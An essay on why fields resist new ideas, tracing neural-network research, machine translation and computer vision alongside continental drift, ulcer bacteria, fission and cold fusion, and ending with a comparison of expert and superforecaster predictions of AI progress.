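In 1988 Papert retold the history of neural networks as the story of Snow White. He and Minsky were the huntsmen who had to kill the princess, neural network research, so that her sister, symbolic AI, could keep Lord DARPA's money. He admitted to "some hostility" and to wanting to stop money and effort going into misleading applications, but denied that their book *Perceptrons* was meant to close the field. More than half of it, he wrote, was about surprising things that perceptrons can do. He and Minsky had asked which tasks networks were good for, while AI researchers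 wanted to know whether networks were good at all. Funding strengthened the habit of judging networks as a whole, because sponsors liked to hear that their money would lead to something more general than the immediate product.

Papert's admission of hostility is credible because it reflected badly on him. His claim that others misread the book is less convincing, because he and Minsky had called multilayer networks sterile in print and by 1988 both had good reason to play that down. Olazaran's conclusions also need some discounting. His school of sociology refuses to explain the outcome of a scientific dispute by one side's technical superiority, so he was bound to look for other causes. The two Navy officials had no such theory but had their own decisions to defend. They remembered a shortage of money, but also a field running out of ideas. Yovits said that investigators "just began to lose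 interest".

Histories of AI may also be one-sided. Garvey (2018) notes in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that most are by insiders with a narrowly American perspective. In Britain, James Lighthill's 1973 report to the Science Research Council gave research on networks and the nervous system as much attention as it gave symbolic AI.

### The revival, and whether it could have come sooner

Neural network research continued through the 1970s mostly outside AI. A few researchers carried on in psychology and neuroscience, with a larger share of them in Europe than before. In 1979 two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson, organized a small meeting in La Jolla, California. Anderson told Olazaran that people were doing the same thing without knowing it. A group formed at the University of California, San Diego, in 1981, and its members met other enthusiasts about once a year in what one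 of them called a "revolutionary cell". Some, including David Rumelhart, had turned to neural networks after growing dissatisfied with symbolic models.

The group's two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) included back-propagation, a method for training a network's middle layers. The method measures the error in the network's answer, works backward from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. One small network learned exclusive or in 2,232 training steps. Paul Werbos had described the method in his 1974 dissertation, but few people had noticed.

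Recognition then came quickly. Papert recalled that in late 1985 he would not have believed the subject was about to spread quickly beyond the technical journals. *The New York Times Book Review* discussed it in January 1987, and a year later he found it central wherever people talked about AI. By then about nineteen years had passed since *Perceptrons*, but a result that could have settled the argument had existed for only the last one or two.

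The main defense of the earlier neglect of neural networks is that the computers of the time could not have supported them anyway. Yovits said that even with more money for Rosenblatt, "the means of implementation were not there", and a large machine would have been pointless. Papert disagreed, writing that the demonstrations behind the revival all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease".

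A rough calculation supports Papert. The exclusive-or network had about ten adjustable numbers, so 2,232 training steps required perhaps a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations. A large computer of 1970 could have done them in seconds. Papert made his point to play down the revival, which he attributed to cultural fashion, but it also suggests that the field lost more than a decade.

The same arithmetic supports Yovits's view of the networks that later transformed AI. Training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won over computer vision researchers in 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The fastest computers of 1970 performed perhaps 30 million a second, so training it on one of them would have taken about 500 years. AlexNet also depended on more than a million labeled photographs, which nobody could have collected before the internet. With more support, researchers could probably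 have shown much earlier that multilayer networks learn, but it is much less likely that they could have shown how well large ones work.

Small demonstrations would not have persuaded Papert. In 1988 he and Minsky warned that the new theories might rest on "quicksand", because all the evidence came from toy problems and networks "scale very badly". Their worry was reasonable, since no computer then was powerful enough to test whether networks would scale, but it turned out to be wrong.

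### Machine translation

In 1988 a team at IBM proposed a statistical approach to translation, in which a program would use a large collection of existing translations to learn which words and phrases correspond. A reviewer for COLING, a leading conference on computational linguistics, replied that researchers had recognized this idea as mistaken by 1950 and that "the crude force of computers is not science". The review shows a dismissive attitude toward the approach, but it did not stop the conference from publishing the paper.

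The paper also offered more of a plan than a result. IBM's researchers published the full mathematics in 1993, and many of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed dated the wider shift to statistics to the late 1990s and early 2000s. Counting from 1993, acceptance took five to ten years. Part of the delay was due to equipment, because outsiders had no convenient software for IBM's method until participants in a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University wrote a free version in 1999.

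Researchers in statistical translation then had their own shock from scale, which *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) compares to the arrival of ChatGPT. Franz Och, one of the inventors of the leading methods, had joined Google in 2004 and published nothing new. In an invited talk in 2005, he showed a chart in which accuracy kept rising each time the training text doubled. A co-author of the paper who was in the room remembered established academics panicking about grant applications they had already submitted, and doctoral students despairing over unfinished dissertations.

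Limited equipment kept universities behind in machine translation for about eight years. Large commercial systems dominated the rankings for translation into English until 2013, when a university group won convincingly on modest hardware, using a more efficient program for building language models.

Linguistic theory did less well. Researchers had often used grammar to improve translations from small amounts of data, and Google tested the promising ideas at full scale. Saphra and colleagues write that Google's statistical system was still a lookup table of phrases when it was retired, and that the work on syntax and meaning had produced no lasting inventions. This minority approach failed even though it got the large test that Rosenblatt never had.

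A team built a translation system around a neural language model in 2006, but the idea won little acceptance until 2014, when a paper that revisited it won the best-paper award at ACL. Within about two years, neural systems dominated the field's annual contests and Google Translate had switched to them. Saphra and colleagues see the award as a sign that the establishment's attitude had shifted. They attribute much of the change to graphics processors, chips made for video games that also suit neural networks. Methods that fit the available chips have an advantage that has little to do with their merit, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery.

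### Computer vision

In 2012, computer vision researchers mostly hand-designed the features, such as edges and corners, that their programs looked for. Yann LeCun of New York University used neural networks that learned their own features. Early that year he withdrew a paper from CVPR, the field's main conference, and explained why in a letter to one of the organizers. He wrote that his system beat all published results on three standard data sets and ran much faster than its competitors. He also wrote that the reviewers gave the paper very low scores and considered it a weakness that the system learned all its features. LeCun was not a neutral judge of his own paper, but a machine-learning conference accepted it a few months later.

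In autumn 2012, a neural network called AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, won the annual ImageNet contest. Each program had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. AlexNet missed 15.3% of the time, while the runner-up missed 26.2%. By 2014, nearly all the contestants were using the same kind of network.

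| Dispute | Earlier public evidence | Result that settled it | Time until broad acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can multilayer networks learn? | Werbos's dissertation, 1974 | Back-propagation demonstrations, 1986 | One to two years |
| Statistics or rules in translation | IBM's first paper, 1988 | IBM's full mathematics, 1993 | Five to ten years |
| Neural or statistical translation | First neural component, 2006 | Contest victories, 2015–2016 | About a year |
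| Learned or hand-designed features in vision | Networks that read handwritten digits, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | One to two years |

In three of the four cases, most of the delay came before the decisive result. The delays afterward are short partly because people tend to call a result decisive if everyone accepted it soon after it appeared. Even so, AlexNet shows how quickly researchers can change their views when the evidence is strong and comes from a contest they already trust.

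### Reviewers, metrics and software

AlexNet needed no reviewer's approval, because the ImageNet contest scored every entry the same way. Benchmarks can therefore help a minority approach once it works, though yearly scoring hurts it until then. Before yearly scoring, DARPA gave grants that required no specific results. One of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed called this funding "patient money".

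One interviewee thought peer review directly punished originality and said that anyone who breaks with the paradigm will get bad reviews, which are "fatal these days". Far more interviewees blamed the growth of the field. They said that most reviewers are now junior, and that the pressure to publish quickly favors work close to current methods because anything else takes longer to start.

Shared software has a similar effect. One interviewee recalled that new students once needed six months to get started and now need a few weeks, because free toolkits handle most of the work. Gururaja and colleagues describe such tools as implicit funding for the methods they support. A researcher with a different idea has to build everything from scratch and still compete on the same benchmarks, which discourages the idea even if nobody disapproves of it.

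These interviews probably understate the problem. All 26 researchers had published at least three papers in the field, so the sample leaves out anyone who left early because of bad reviews or lack of money.

### GPT-3 and "API science"

The NLP researchers who frowned on papers about GPT-3 objected to how OpenAI provided the model, as well as to paying for it. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let people use it through an API, which allows a program to send in text and receive the model's answer. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that critics dismissed such research as "API science". They considered it product research that nobody could reproduce. Others replied that they needed to use the API to work at the frontier.

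The critics had a good case, because repeating an experiment requires the same model, and only OpenAI could guarantee that. Nobody outside the company could properly check whether the model had memorized a test without its training data, or look inside it for an explanation without its weights. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so the 2020 experiments can no longer be rerun exactly.

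Most of the researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed doubted that experiments on closed models were valid science. One, who worked on LLMs in industry, compared closed models to the Large Hadron Collider, which is also one of a kind. Gururaja and colleagues point out that the collider, unlike those models, is a public project.

One interviewee remembered that everybody knew Google's translation system was better, because it learned from the whole internet, but nobody expected academics to match it. This convention was useful because it let universities keep working on smaller systems until they caught up in 2013. The attitude is older than GPT-3, so it is harder to dismiss as an excuse for ignoring that model.

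The convention did more harm with GPT-3. The field was arguing about what the largest models could do, and a paper about a smaller open model could be perfectly reproducible and still reveal little about that. Trying GPT-3 himself changed Christopher Potts's mind. By discouraging papers about it, the field made it less likely that researchers without access would see evidence like his. The 2022 survey showed that many of them already misjudged what their colleagues thought about scaling.

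Reviewers could have protected reproducibility with fewer drawbacks by asking for the date of each test, the exact prompts and all of the model's answers, and by accepting that such papers record what a system did at a particular time. Astronomers similarly publish observations of a supernova even though nobody can repeat them. Open models also made the dilemma less severe. By 2022 a large international collaboration had trained and publicly released a model about as large as GPT-3. Saphra and colleagues note that BERT, once out of reach for many small academic laboratories, already ran on an ordinary laptop.

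### What kept minority work alive

Neural network research survived because funders outside the main system kept supporting it. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began funding a program under Hinton that brought together researchers from several universities, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, the three credited this group with reviving interest in deep networks, those with many layers, around 2006. CIFAR had sponsored their work, so they were not neutral, but the dates are consistent with their account. Hinton's team won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

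Companies had their own reasons to fund research. LeCun developed his early neural networks at Bell Labs, whose parent company wanted machines that could read handwriting. By the late 1990s, a system based on those networks was reading more than a tenth of the checks in the United States. IBM supported statistical translation, Google produced the transformer and OpenAI built GPT-3. An industrial laboratory can ignore a hostile review if its managers like the results, but it can also withhold those results, as Google did until Och's talk.

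Small grants are enough to keep an approach alive. The Office of Naval Research could have supported at least twenty projects at $50,000 each for the price of one million-dollar ARPA project. But small grants may not be enough to prove an approach right if its advantage appears only at scale. Money also isn't the only barrier, since the star biologists whose deaths let newcomers into their fields had seldom sat on the panels that award grants.

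Patient funding is easy to admire after AlexNet, partly because approaches that were funded for years and led nowhere are rarely written about. Denicoff had heard many researchers say that they would have succeeded with another year or "just one more million dollars". In his experience, a program made 80% or 90% of its progress in the first few years. Neural networks turned out to be a major exception, but in the 1960s he could not have known which of the researchers asking for another year would be right.

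## Resistance in other sciences, including cases where the resisters were right

In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber pointed out in *Science* that historians had written a great deal about churches and governments that resisted discoveries, but much less about scientists who did. His paper, "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery", traced scientists' resistance partly to their ideas and partly to their social position. Scientists may reject a discovery because it contradicts an accepted theory, breaks their rules of good method or conflicts with their religion. They may also reject it because the discoverer is unknown, comes from another specialty, belongs to a rival school or is much younger than they are.

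One of Barber's examples is a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that reached the British Association without its author's name. The committee turned it down as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who wrote it.

Barber added that none of this proved that scientists resist more discoveries than they accept. It also doesn't prove that their resistance is usually a mistake, because the pressures he listed are just as strong when the supposed discovery is false.

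### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and distant continents have similar fossils and rock formations. The established explanation for these similarities was that land between the continents had sunk as the earth cooled and shrank. This conflicted with gravity measurements, which had already shown that continents float on denser material and so could not have sunk to become ocean floor.

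In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes rejects the usual explanation that geologists dismissed drift because nobody could say what moved the continents. Geologists debated several mechanisms in the 1920s, and many thought the British geologist Arthur Holmes had found the right one. He argued that heat from radioactivity makes the rock beneath the crust circulate slowly and carry the continents along. Scientists now generally accept this account.

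Oreskes thinks continental drift clashed with American geologists' existing commitments. They admired modest theories that stayed close to observation and believed in weighing several explanations at once, so Wegener's single grand idea struck them as autocratic. They reconstructed the past by assuming that the earth had always worked much as it does now, and moving continents put those reconstructions in doubt. Americans had also predicted gravity across their country very precisely by assuming that differences in the density of the crust, rather than its thickness, balance the weight of mountains. Drift would have squeezed the crust into different thicknesses, so they rejected it rather than give up the assumption.

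In 1933 two American geologists explained matching fossils on different continents by proposing that narrow land bridges had risen between the continents and later sunk. The fossils were the only evidence for the bridges. Many geologists accepted this explanation, although it is a good example of what Lakatos called a degenerating adjustment.

Some of the objections to Wegener's theory of continental drift were sound. The forces he suggested were far too weak to move continents, and he thought Greenland was moving west by more than ten meters a year, when continents move only a few centimeters. A geologist in 1925 could reasonably have doubted him, though it was less reasonable to dismiss the whole idea as bad science.

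In the 1950s, British geophysicists found from the magnetism of old rocks that either the continents or the magnetic poles had moved. By the end of the decade, comparisons with India and Australia pointed to the continents. A proper test came in 1963, with the prediction that if new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward while the earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, the floor should carry parallel stripes of opposite magnetism. The Office of Naval Research, which had also funded Rosenblatt's perceptron, had paid for many of the surveys that could reveal such stripes. Researchers confirmed the prediction by 1966, and others worked out the theory of plate tectonics in 1967 and 1968.

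Geologists therefore accepted continental drift about 55 years after Wegener proposed it, about ten years after the comparisons of magnetism, and only a year or two after the evidence from the stripes.

### Ulcer bacteria

The discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers is a popular story about medical dogma. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample in 1979. Barry Marshall, a young doctor, joined him in 1981. Most physicians believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria and that excess acid caused ulcers. Marshall submitted his findings to an Australian conference in 1983, and the organizers accepted 59 of the 67 submissions but rejected his.

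The acid theory of ulcers had good evidence behind it. Kimball Atwood, writing for Science-Based Medicine, points out that acid-reducing drugs healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the drugs, which suggested that acid wasn't the only cause, but another course healed them again.

In *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (1997) traced, year by year, the evidence that bacteria cause ulcers. At most stages, a doubter still had a reasonable objection.

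| Published | Evidence | Remaining objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers in a study of 100 people had the bacterium | The bacteria might simply thrive where there is already an ulcer |
| 1985 | Marshall swallowed the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach | He did not develop an ulcer |
| 1988 | Within a year, ulcers returned in 21% of patients free of the bacterium and 84% of those who still had it | Bismuth, used in the treatment, might heal ulcers in some other way |
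| 1993 | An Austrian trial succeeded with antibiotics and no bismuth | Nobody had caused an ulcer by infecting someone |

In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with Helicobacter pylori. That was ten years after Marshall and Warren's paper, but only about seven after studies began to show that eliminating the bacteria prevented most relapses. Marshall had come to think that acceptance would have to wait for a new generation of specialists, much as Planck might have predicted. Thagard considers this too pessimistic, since medical researchers were increasingly accepting the theory by the mid-1990s, though practicing doctors were much slower to do so.

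Walter Peterson, one of the skeptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall came across as a zealot and had called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia". But the criticism Peterson published in 1991 was that bismuth might explain the cures. The Austrian trial tested that possibility, so his skepticism probably improved the evidence.

Loyalty to the acid theory did make some people slower to accept that a bacterium caused ulcers. Bacteriologists quickly accepted that the stomach contained a new species of bacterium, but many gastroenterologists, who already had an explanation of ulcers and an effective treatment, resisted the claim that it caused disease. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it is much easier to show that a bacterium exists than that it causes ulcers.

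Atwood doubts that dogmatism explains much. He notes that doctors in the same period accepted infectious causes for Lyme disease, Legionnaires' disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS. These comparisons are weak because doctors had only recently recognized most of these diseases and had no long-established theory of them to defend.

The idea that bacteria cause ulcers long predates Warren. The usual account is that it disappeared because the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in more than 1,000 stomach samples in the early 1950s and found none. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analyzed papers from the preceding decade and found that researchers had already abandoned the idea. Historians of continental drift have similarly blamed a 1926 symposium for turning American geologists against Wegener, but Newman (1995)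 disputes this in *American Intransigence*. A single event, such as Palmer's study, the symposium or the publication of Minsky and Papert's book on perceptrons, makes a simpler story than a field's gradual loss of interest.

The Greek doctor John Lykoudis may have been curing ulcers with antibiotics from 1958. He claimed to have treated 30,000 patients, but he never identified the bacteria responsible, and his records don't show how most patients fared. In 1966 an American medical journal rejected his paper. The next year he asked the Greek government for a trial in which 50 patients would get his treatment and 50 the standard one. The government refused, and in 1968 the Athens Medical Association fined him.

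Atwood observes that Lykoudis behaved much like a quack, so the authorities had good reason not to believe him. They had a much weaker reason to refuse the trial, because it would have required few resources and Lykoudis himself had said that a failure would make him a laughingstock.

### Nuclear fission

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had a good argument. In the experiments of the time, most of the protons that physicists fired at atoms missed or bounced off, so the apparatus used far more energy than it released.

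But James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, in Rutherford's own laboratory. A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus doesn't repel it. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of Rutherford's speech and soon thought of a chain reaction. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could set off two more nuclei, then four, and so on. After 30 doublings, there would be about a billion neutrons. Szilard did not know which element would do this. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

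In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced radioactive substances they couldn't identify. They ruled out the elements from uranium down to lead and concluded that they had probably made a new element heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack replied that September that they should have checked all the known elements, because the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces.

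Hardly anyone pursued Noddack's suggestion that a nucleus could break into large pieces. No known reaction had knocked more than a small fragment off a nucleus, and physicists could not see how a large piece would escape. Noddack offered no mechanism and did no experiment. Her reputation had also suffered because other chemists could not reproduce her earlier claimed discovery of element 43. The case fits Barber's list of sources of resistance well, since she was a chemist criticizing physicists and contradicting their theory.

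In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained how a nucleus could stretch and split like a drop of liquid. Physicists elsewhere confirmed the result almost immediately. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan less than seven years later.

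Noddack's suggestion was a guess, and believing it in 1934 would have been rash. But testing it would have been easy, because chemists already knew how to look for lighter elements. For four years, physicists in several countries split uranium without realizing it, so nobody could assess the danger. The delay was lucky in one respect, because if Fermi had recognized fission in 1934, Nazi Germany would have had five years of peace to work on a bomb.

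### Cold fusion

On March 23, 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had used a palladium electrode to pass an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium. They said the apparatus gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain.

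Fleischmann and Pons's claim of room-temperature fusion contradicted well-established theory, because fusion normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees. When deuterium nuclei fuse, about half of the reactions release a neutron. One watt of heat from fusion should therefore produce about a trillion neutrons a second, and the neutrons from several watts would have killed anyone working nearby. Fleischmann and Pons reported only about a billionth of the neutrons that their claimed heat implied.

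Nearly every source of resistance on Barber's list was present in the cold fusion case. Two chemists claimed that physicists had missed something enormous, and many of those physicists depended on large grants for conventional fusion research. But physicists and chemists still tried the experiment. Within weeks, groups at Caltech, MIT and Britain's Harwell laboratory reported that they could not reproduce the effect. Georgia Tech announced a confirmation and withdrew it days later, after its researchers found that their neutron detector was sensitive to heat.

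In November 1989 a panel of the US Department of Energy found the evidence for cold fusion unpersuasive. It advised against a special research program but was sympathetic to modest funding for careful experiments. A team funded by Google searched again for several years and reported in 2019 that it had found no sign of cold fusion.

Physicists were right to reject cold fusion, even though they had an interest in conventional fusion. Their rejection was also much better founded than the neglect of Noddack, because it followed an attempt to repeat the experiment.

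### Why resistance can be useful

The chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote the best-known defense of scientific orthodoxy, had himself suffered from it. During the First World War, he published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. It conflicted with what scientists then believed about the forces between atoms, and Einstein was among those who objected. Physicists revised their view of those forces in 1930, but Polanyi's theory took decades to gain acceptance.

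In *Science* in 1963, Polanyi defended the colleagues who had rejected his theory. He argued that science needs a shared view of what is plausible, because journals and laboratories would otherwise waste time on nonsense. He liked to mention a table in *Nature* that gave the lengths of various animals' pregnancies as whole-number multiples of π days. The numbers fit well, but no biologist would take them seriously. A standard strict enough to exclude such claims will also exclude some true ones, and Polanyi accepted that his theory had been one of them.

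The molecular biologist Gunther Stent made a similar argument in 1972. He called a discovery premature if nobody can connect it to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. Noddack's suggestion seems to fit this description. Hook explains in *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* that Stent thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore such claims, because following them all up would swamp research with false leads.

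In a 1963 essay on the function of dogma, Kuhn argued that commitment to an established theory helps science even when the theory is wrong, because researchers who are sure of it work it out in more and more detail and so run into its failures. Someone who gave up the theory at the first odd result would never learn which odd results mattered. Peterson's doubts about bismuth are a small example of resistance that led to a better experiment.

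These defenses work best when mistakes are easy to correct. If geologists wrongly reject continental drift, the next generation can still study the continents, and the main loss is time. Ulcers are a harder case, because they affect up to 10% of people, and patients kept relapsing while doctors waited for better trials. If scientists wrongly dismiss a warning about something that could kill millions, they may have no chance to reconsider it later. Polanyi and Kuhn were writing about what scientists should believe and study, and their arguments don't automatically extend to what a government should guard against.

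### The false claims nobody remembers

Cases such as Wegener's make resistance seem wrong more often than it is, because people seldom write histories of bad ideas that went nowhere. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 50 of 1,000 bold claims were true, and a field rejected 90% of the false ones and 40% of the true ones, 20 of its 875 rejections would be mistakes.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
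| Rejected | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Accepted | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The field wrongly rejects 20 claims and rightly rejects 855, so about 98% of its rejections are correct. History books cover the 20 mistakes. A reader who knows only those cases will think the field rejects good ideas out of prejudice, and may conclude that rejection is a sign of genius.

A more open-minded field would also accept more false claims. If it rejected only 10% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, it would accept 15 more true claims and 285 more false ones, or 19 additional false claims for every additional true one. That might be worthwhile if testing is cheap, as with Lykoudis's trial, but not if every claim needs expensive equipment such as a particle accelerator.

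Accounts of resistance in science still commonly generalize from cases where the resisters were wrong. *The puzzle of scientific progress*, published in 2026, cites Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, and John Snow, who worked out that cholera spreads through water, as evidence that resistance to disruptive ideas is a recurring human failing. Both men were right, but such examples can't show how often resistance is wrong because they leave out the cases where the resisters were right.

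Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, traced the citations of all 450,000 articles indexed in 1980, rather than starting with famous ones. Only 60, or 1.3 in 10,000, received few citations for five years and then became highly cited over the next fifteen.

This is good evidence that long neglect followed by success is rare, but citations measure attention rather than belief. Wegener's theory was famous while geologists were rejecting it, so it would not have counted as neglected. The method also misses good ideas that nobody ever revived. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) found that Eugene Garfield's 1980 paper on delayed recognition had received only 10 citations from other researchers by 2004. Interest then grew, with 19 citations in 2018 alone, and Mir and Ausloos classify Garfield's paper as a case of delayed recognition.

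### Failed promises about AI

AI researchers had often seen bold claims turn out to be false. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a few dozen Russian sentences into English. One of the project's leaders suggested that machine translation might be a reality in important fields within three to five years. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding disappeared.

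In 1958 Herbert Simon, a founder of symbolic AI, and Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 1985 computers could not reliably recognize a face or hold an ordinary conversation.

A more recent failure was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He said hospitals should therefore stop training them. AI became good at finding many abnormalities in scans, but radiologists also do other work, and demand for scans kept growing. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed about 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant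 only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

A researcher who had watched such promises fail had good reason to distrust the next one. But each of these promises was wrong mainly about timing. Machine translation and computer chess both succeeded, decades late. Skeptics were right to doubt Simon's twenty-year forecast, but the claim that machines would never do such things was also a forecast, with no better evidence behind it.

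A field's record of broken promises is more useful for judging forecasts than for judging experiments. Suppose the record lowers a researcher's initial confidence that a new method is general from 20% to 5%. The method then passes a test that a general method is eight times as likely to pass as a narrow one. By Bayes' rule, the researcher's confidence should rise from 5% to 30%, while that of a colleague unaware of the past failures should rise from 20% to 67%. The researcher is right to remain more doubtful, but should give the test as much weight as the colleague does. Past failures make the result less informative only if the same kind of test has been misleading before.

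### When the claim is a warning

In early 1939, soon after the discovery of fission, Szilard wanted physicists to keep their work on chain reactions secret. By Szilard's account, Fermi considered a chain reaction only a remote possibility, and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means they might die of it.

Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions. Fermi was following the ordinary standard of scientific belief, under which you should not assert a claim that has a 10% chance of being true, but Szilard and Rabi were asking what to do given that chance.

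The answer depends on costs as well as probability. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and fully prevents the harm, while ignoring a real danger costs 50. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, doing nothing has an expected cost of 50*p*. The precaution pays when

50*p* > 1, or *p* > 2%.

A person can be 95% sure that a warning is false and still have good reason to act on it. If the precaution works only half the time, the minimum chance of the warning being true that justifies acting doubles from 2% to 4%.

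The invented field with 1,000 claims shows that a field should sometimes take precautions against warnings it is right to disbelieve. Of the 875 claims it rejected, 20 were true, or 2.3%, which is just above the threshold. If all 875 had been warnings, taking precautions against every one would have cost 875 units and prevented 1,000 units of harm. If the precautions had worked only half the time, however, they would have cost 375 units more than they saved.

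The main objection to this reasoning is that it justifies acting on any sufficiently frightening claim. If the predicted harm is 50 million units instead of 50, the precaution is worthwhile at a probability of one in 50 million, and nobody can show that a warning is less likely than that to be true. Anyone who wants attention or money then has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Precautions can also conflict, since delaying a technology because it might kill people may delay the cures it would have produced.

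Precautions can do terrible harm. In the early twentieth century, some psychiatrists became convinced that bacteria in the mouth and other organs caused insanity. As Atwood recounts in Science-Based Medicine, they pulled out patients' teeth and tonsils, and in stubborn cases removed stomachs or colons. The warning they acted on had little evidence behind it.

The objection rules out using the size of a threat as a substitute for evidence, but it doesn't defeat the threshold itself. The probability has to be based on evidence, such as an experiment, a known mechanism or the record of similar warnings. Fermi's 10% was a rough guess, but it concerned a specific process that physicists could test, and by spring 1939 they had shown that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons. The case for a precaution also has to account for the harm it might do.

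Testing a warning often takes much less effort than acting on it in full. A trial of 100 patients would have settled whether to take Lykoudis seriously, and a chemist could have checked Noddack's suggestion without believing it. Warnings are hardest to handle when nobody can test them without running the risk they describe, because the decision then rests on probability estimates that may be off by a factor of ten.

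## Who forecast AI progress better, insiders or outsiders

Nobody can say whether Fermi's 10% was a good estimate, because it was a single forecast about a single event. Forecasts about AI are easier to judge. Since 2016, several groups have recorded what they expected AI to do and by when, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. The forecasters included both people who had worked in AI for years and people with no connection to the field.

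Comparing insiders' and outsiders' forecasts can test whether researchers underestimated language models because they had invested in older methods. If so, people without that investment should have done better. Someone who forecasts elections as a hobby, for example, has no research or doctoral students whose prospects depend on those methods.

### The 2022 tournament

The most direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Participants were either superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts) or experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other possible threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people worked through four stages over four months. The rules rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that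 made other people's forecasts more accurate. The tournament ended on October 31, 2022, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. On four of them, AI systems did much better than most participants had expected. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

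| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (problems from high school mathematics contests) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

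Both groups were badly surprised, and the generalists were surprised more. The investment explanation predicts the opposite.

However, the four results are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. The experts gave that surprise two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four probabilities together exaggerates the experts' lead, to about 65 times, because it treats the results as independent.

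Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

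Expecting little change is a good habit for most questions, and people who forecast elections and wars have probably learned it from experience, but it led them to underestimate AI progress.

The participants expected too much of climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The experts were further off than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps experts expect more of the technology they study, and the AI experts were lucky that theirs moved fast, but two technologies are too few to tell.

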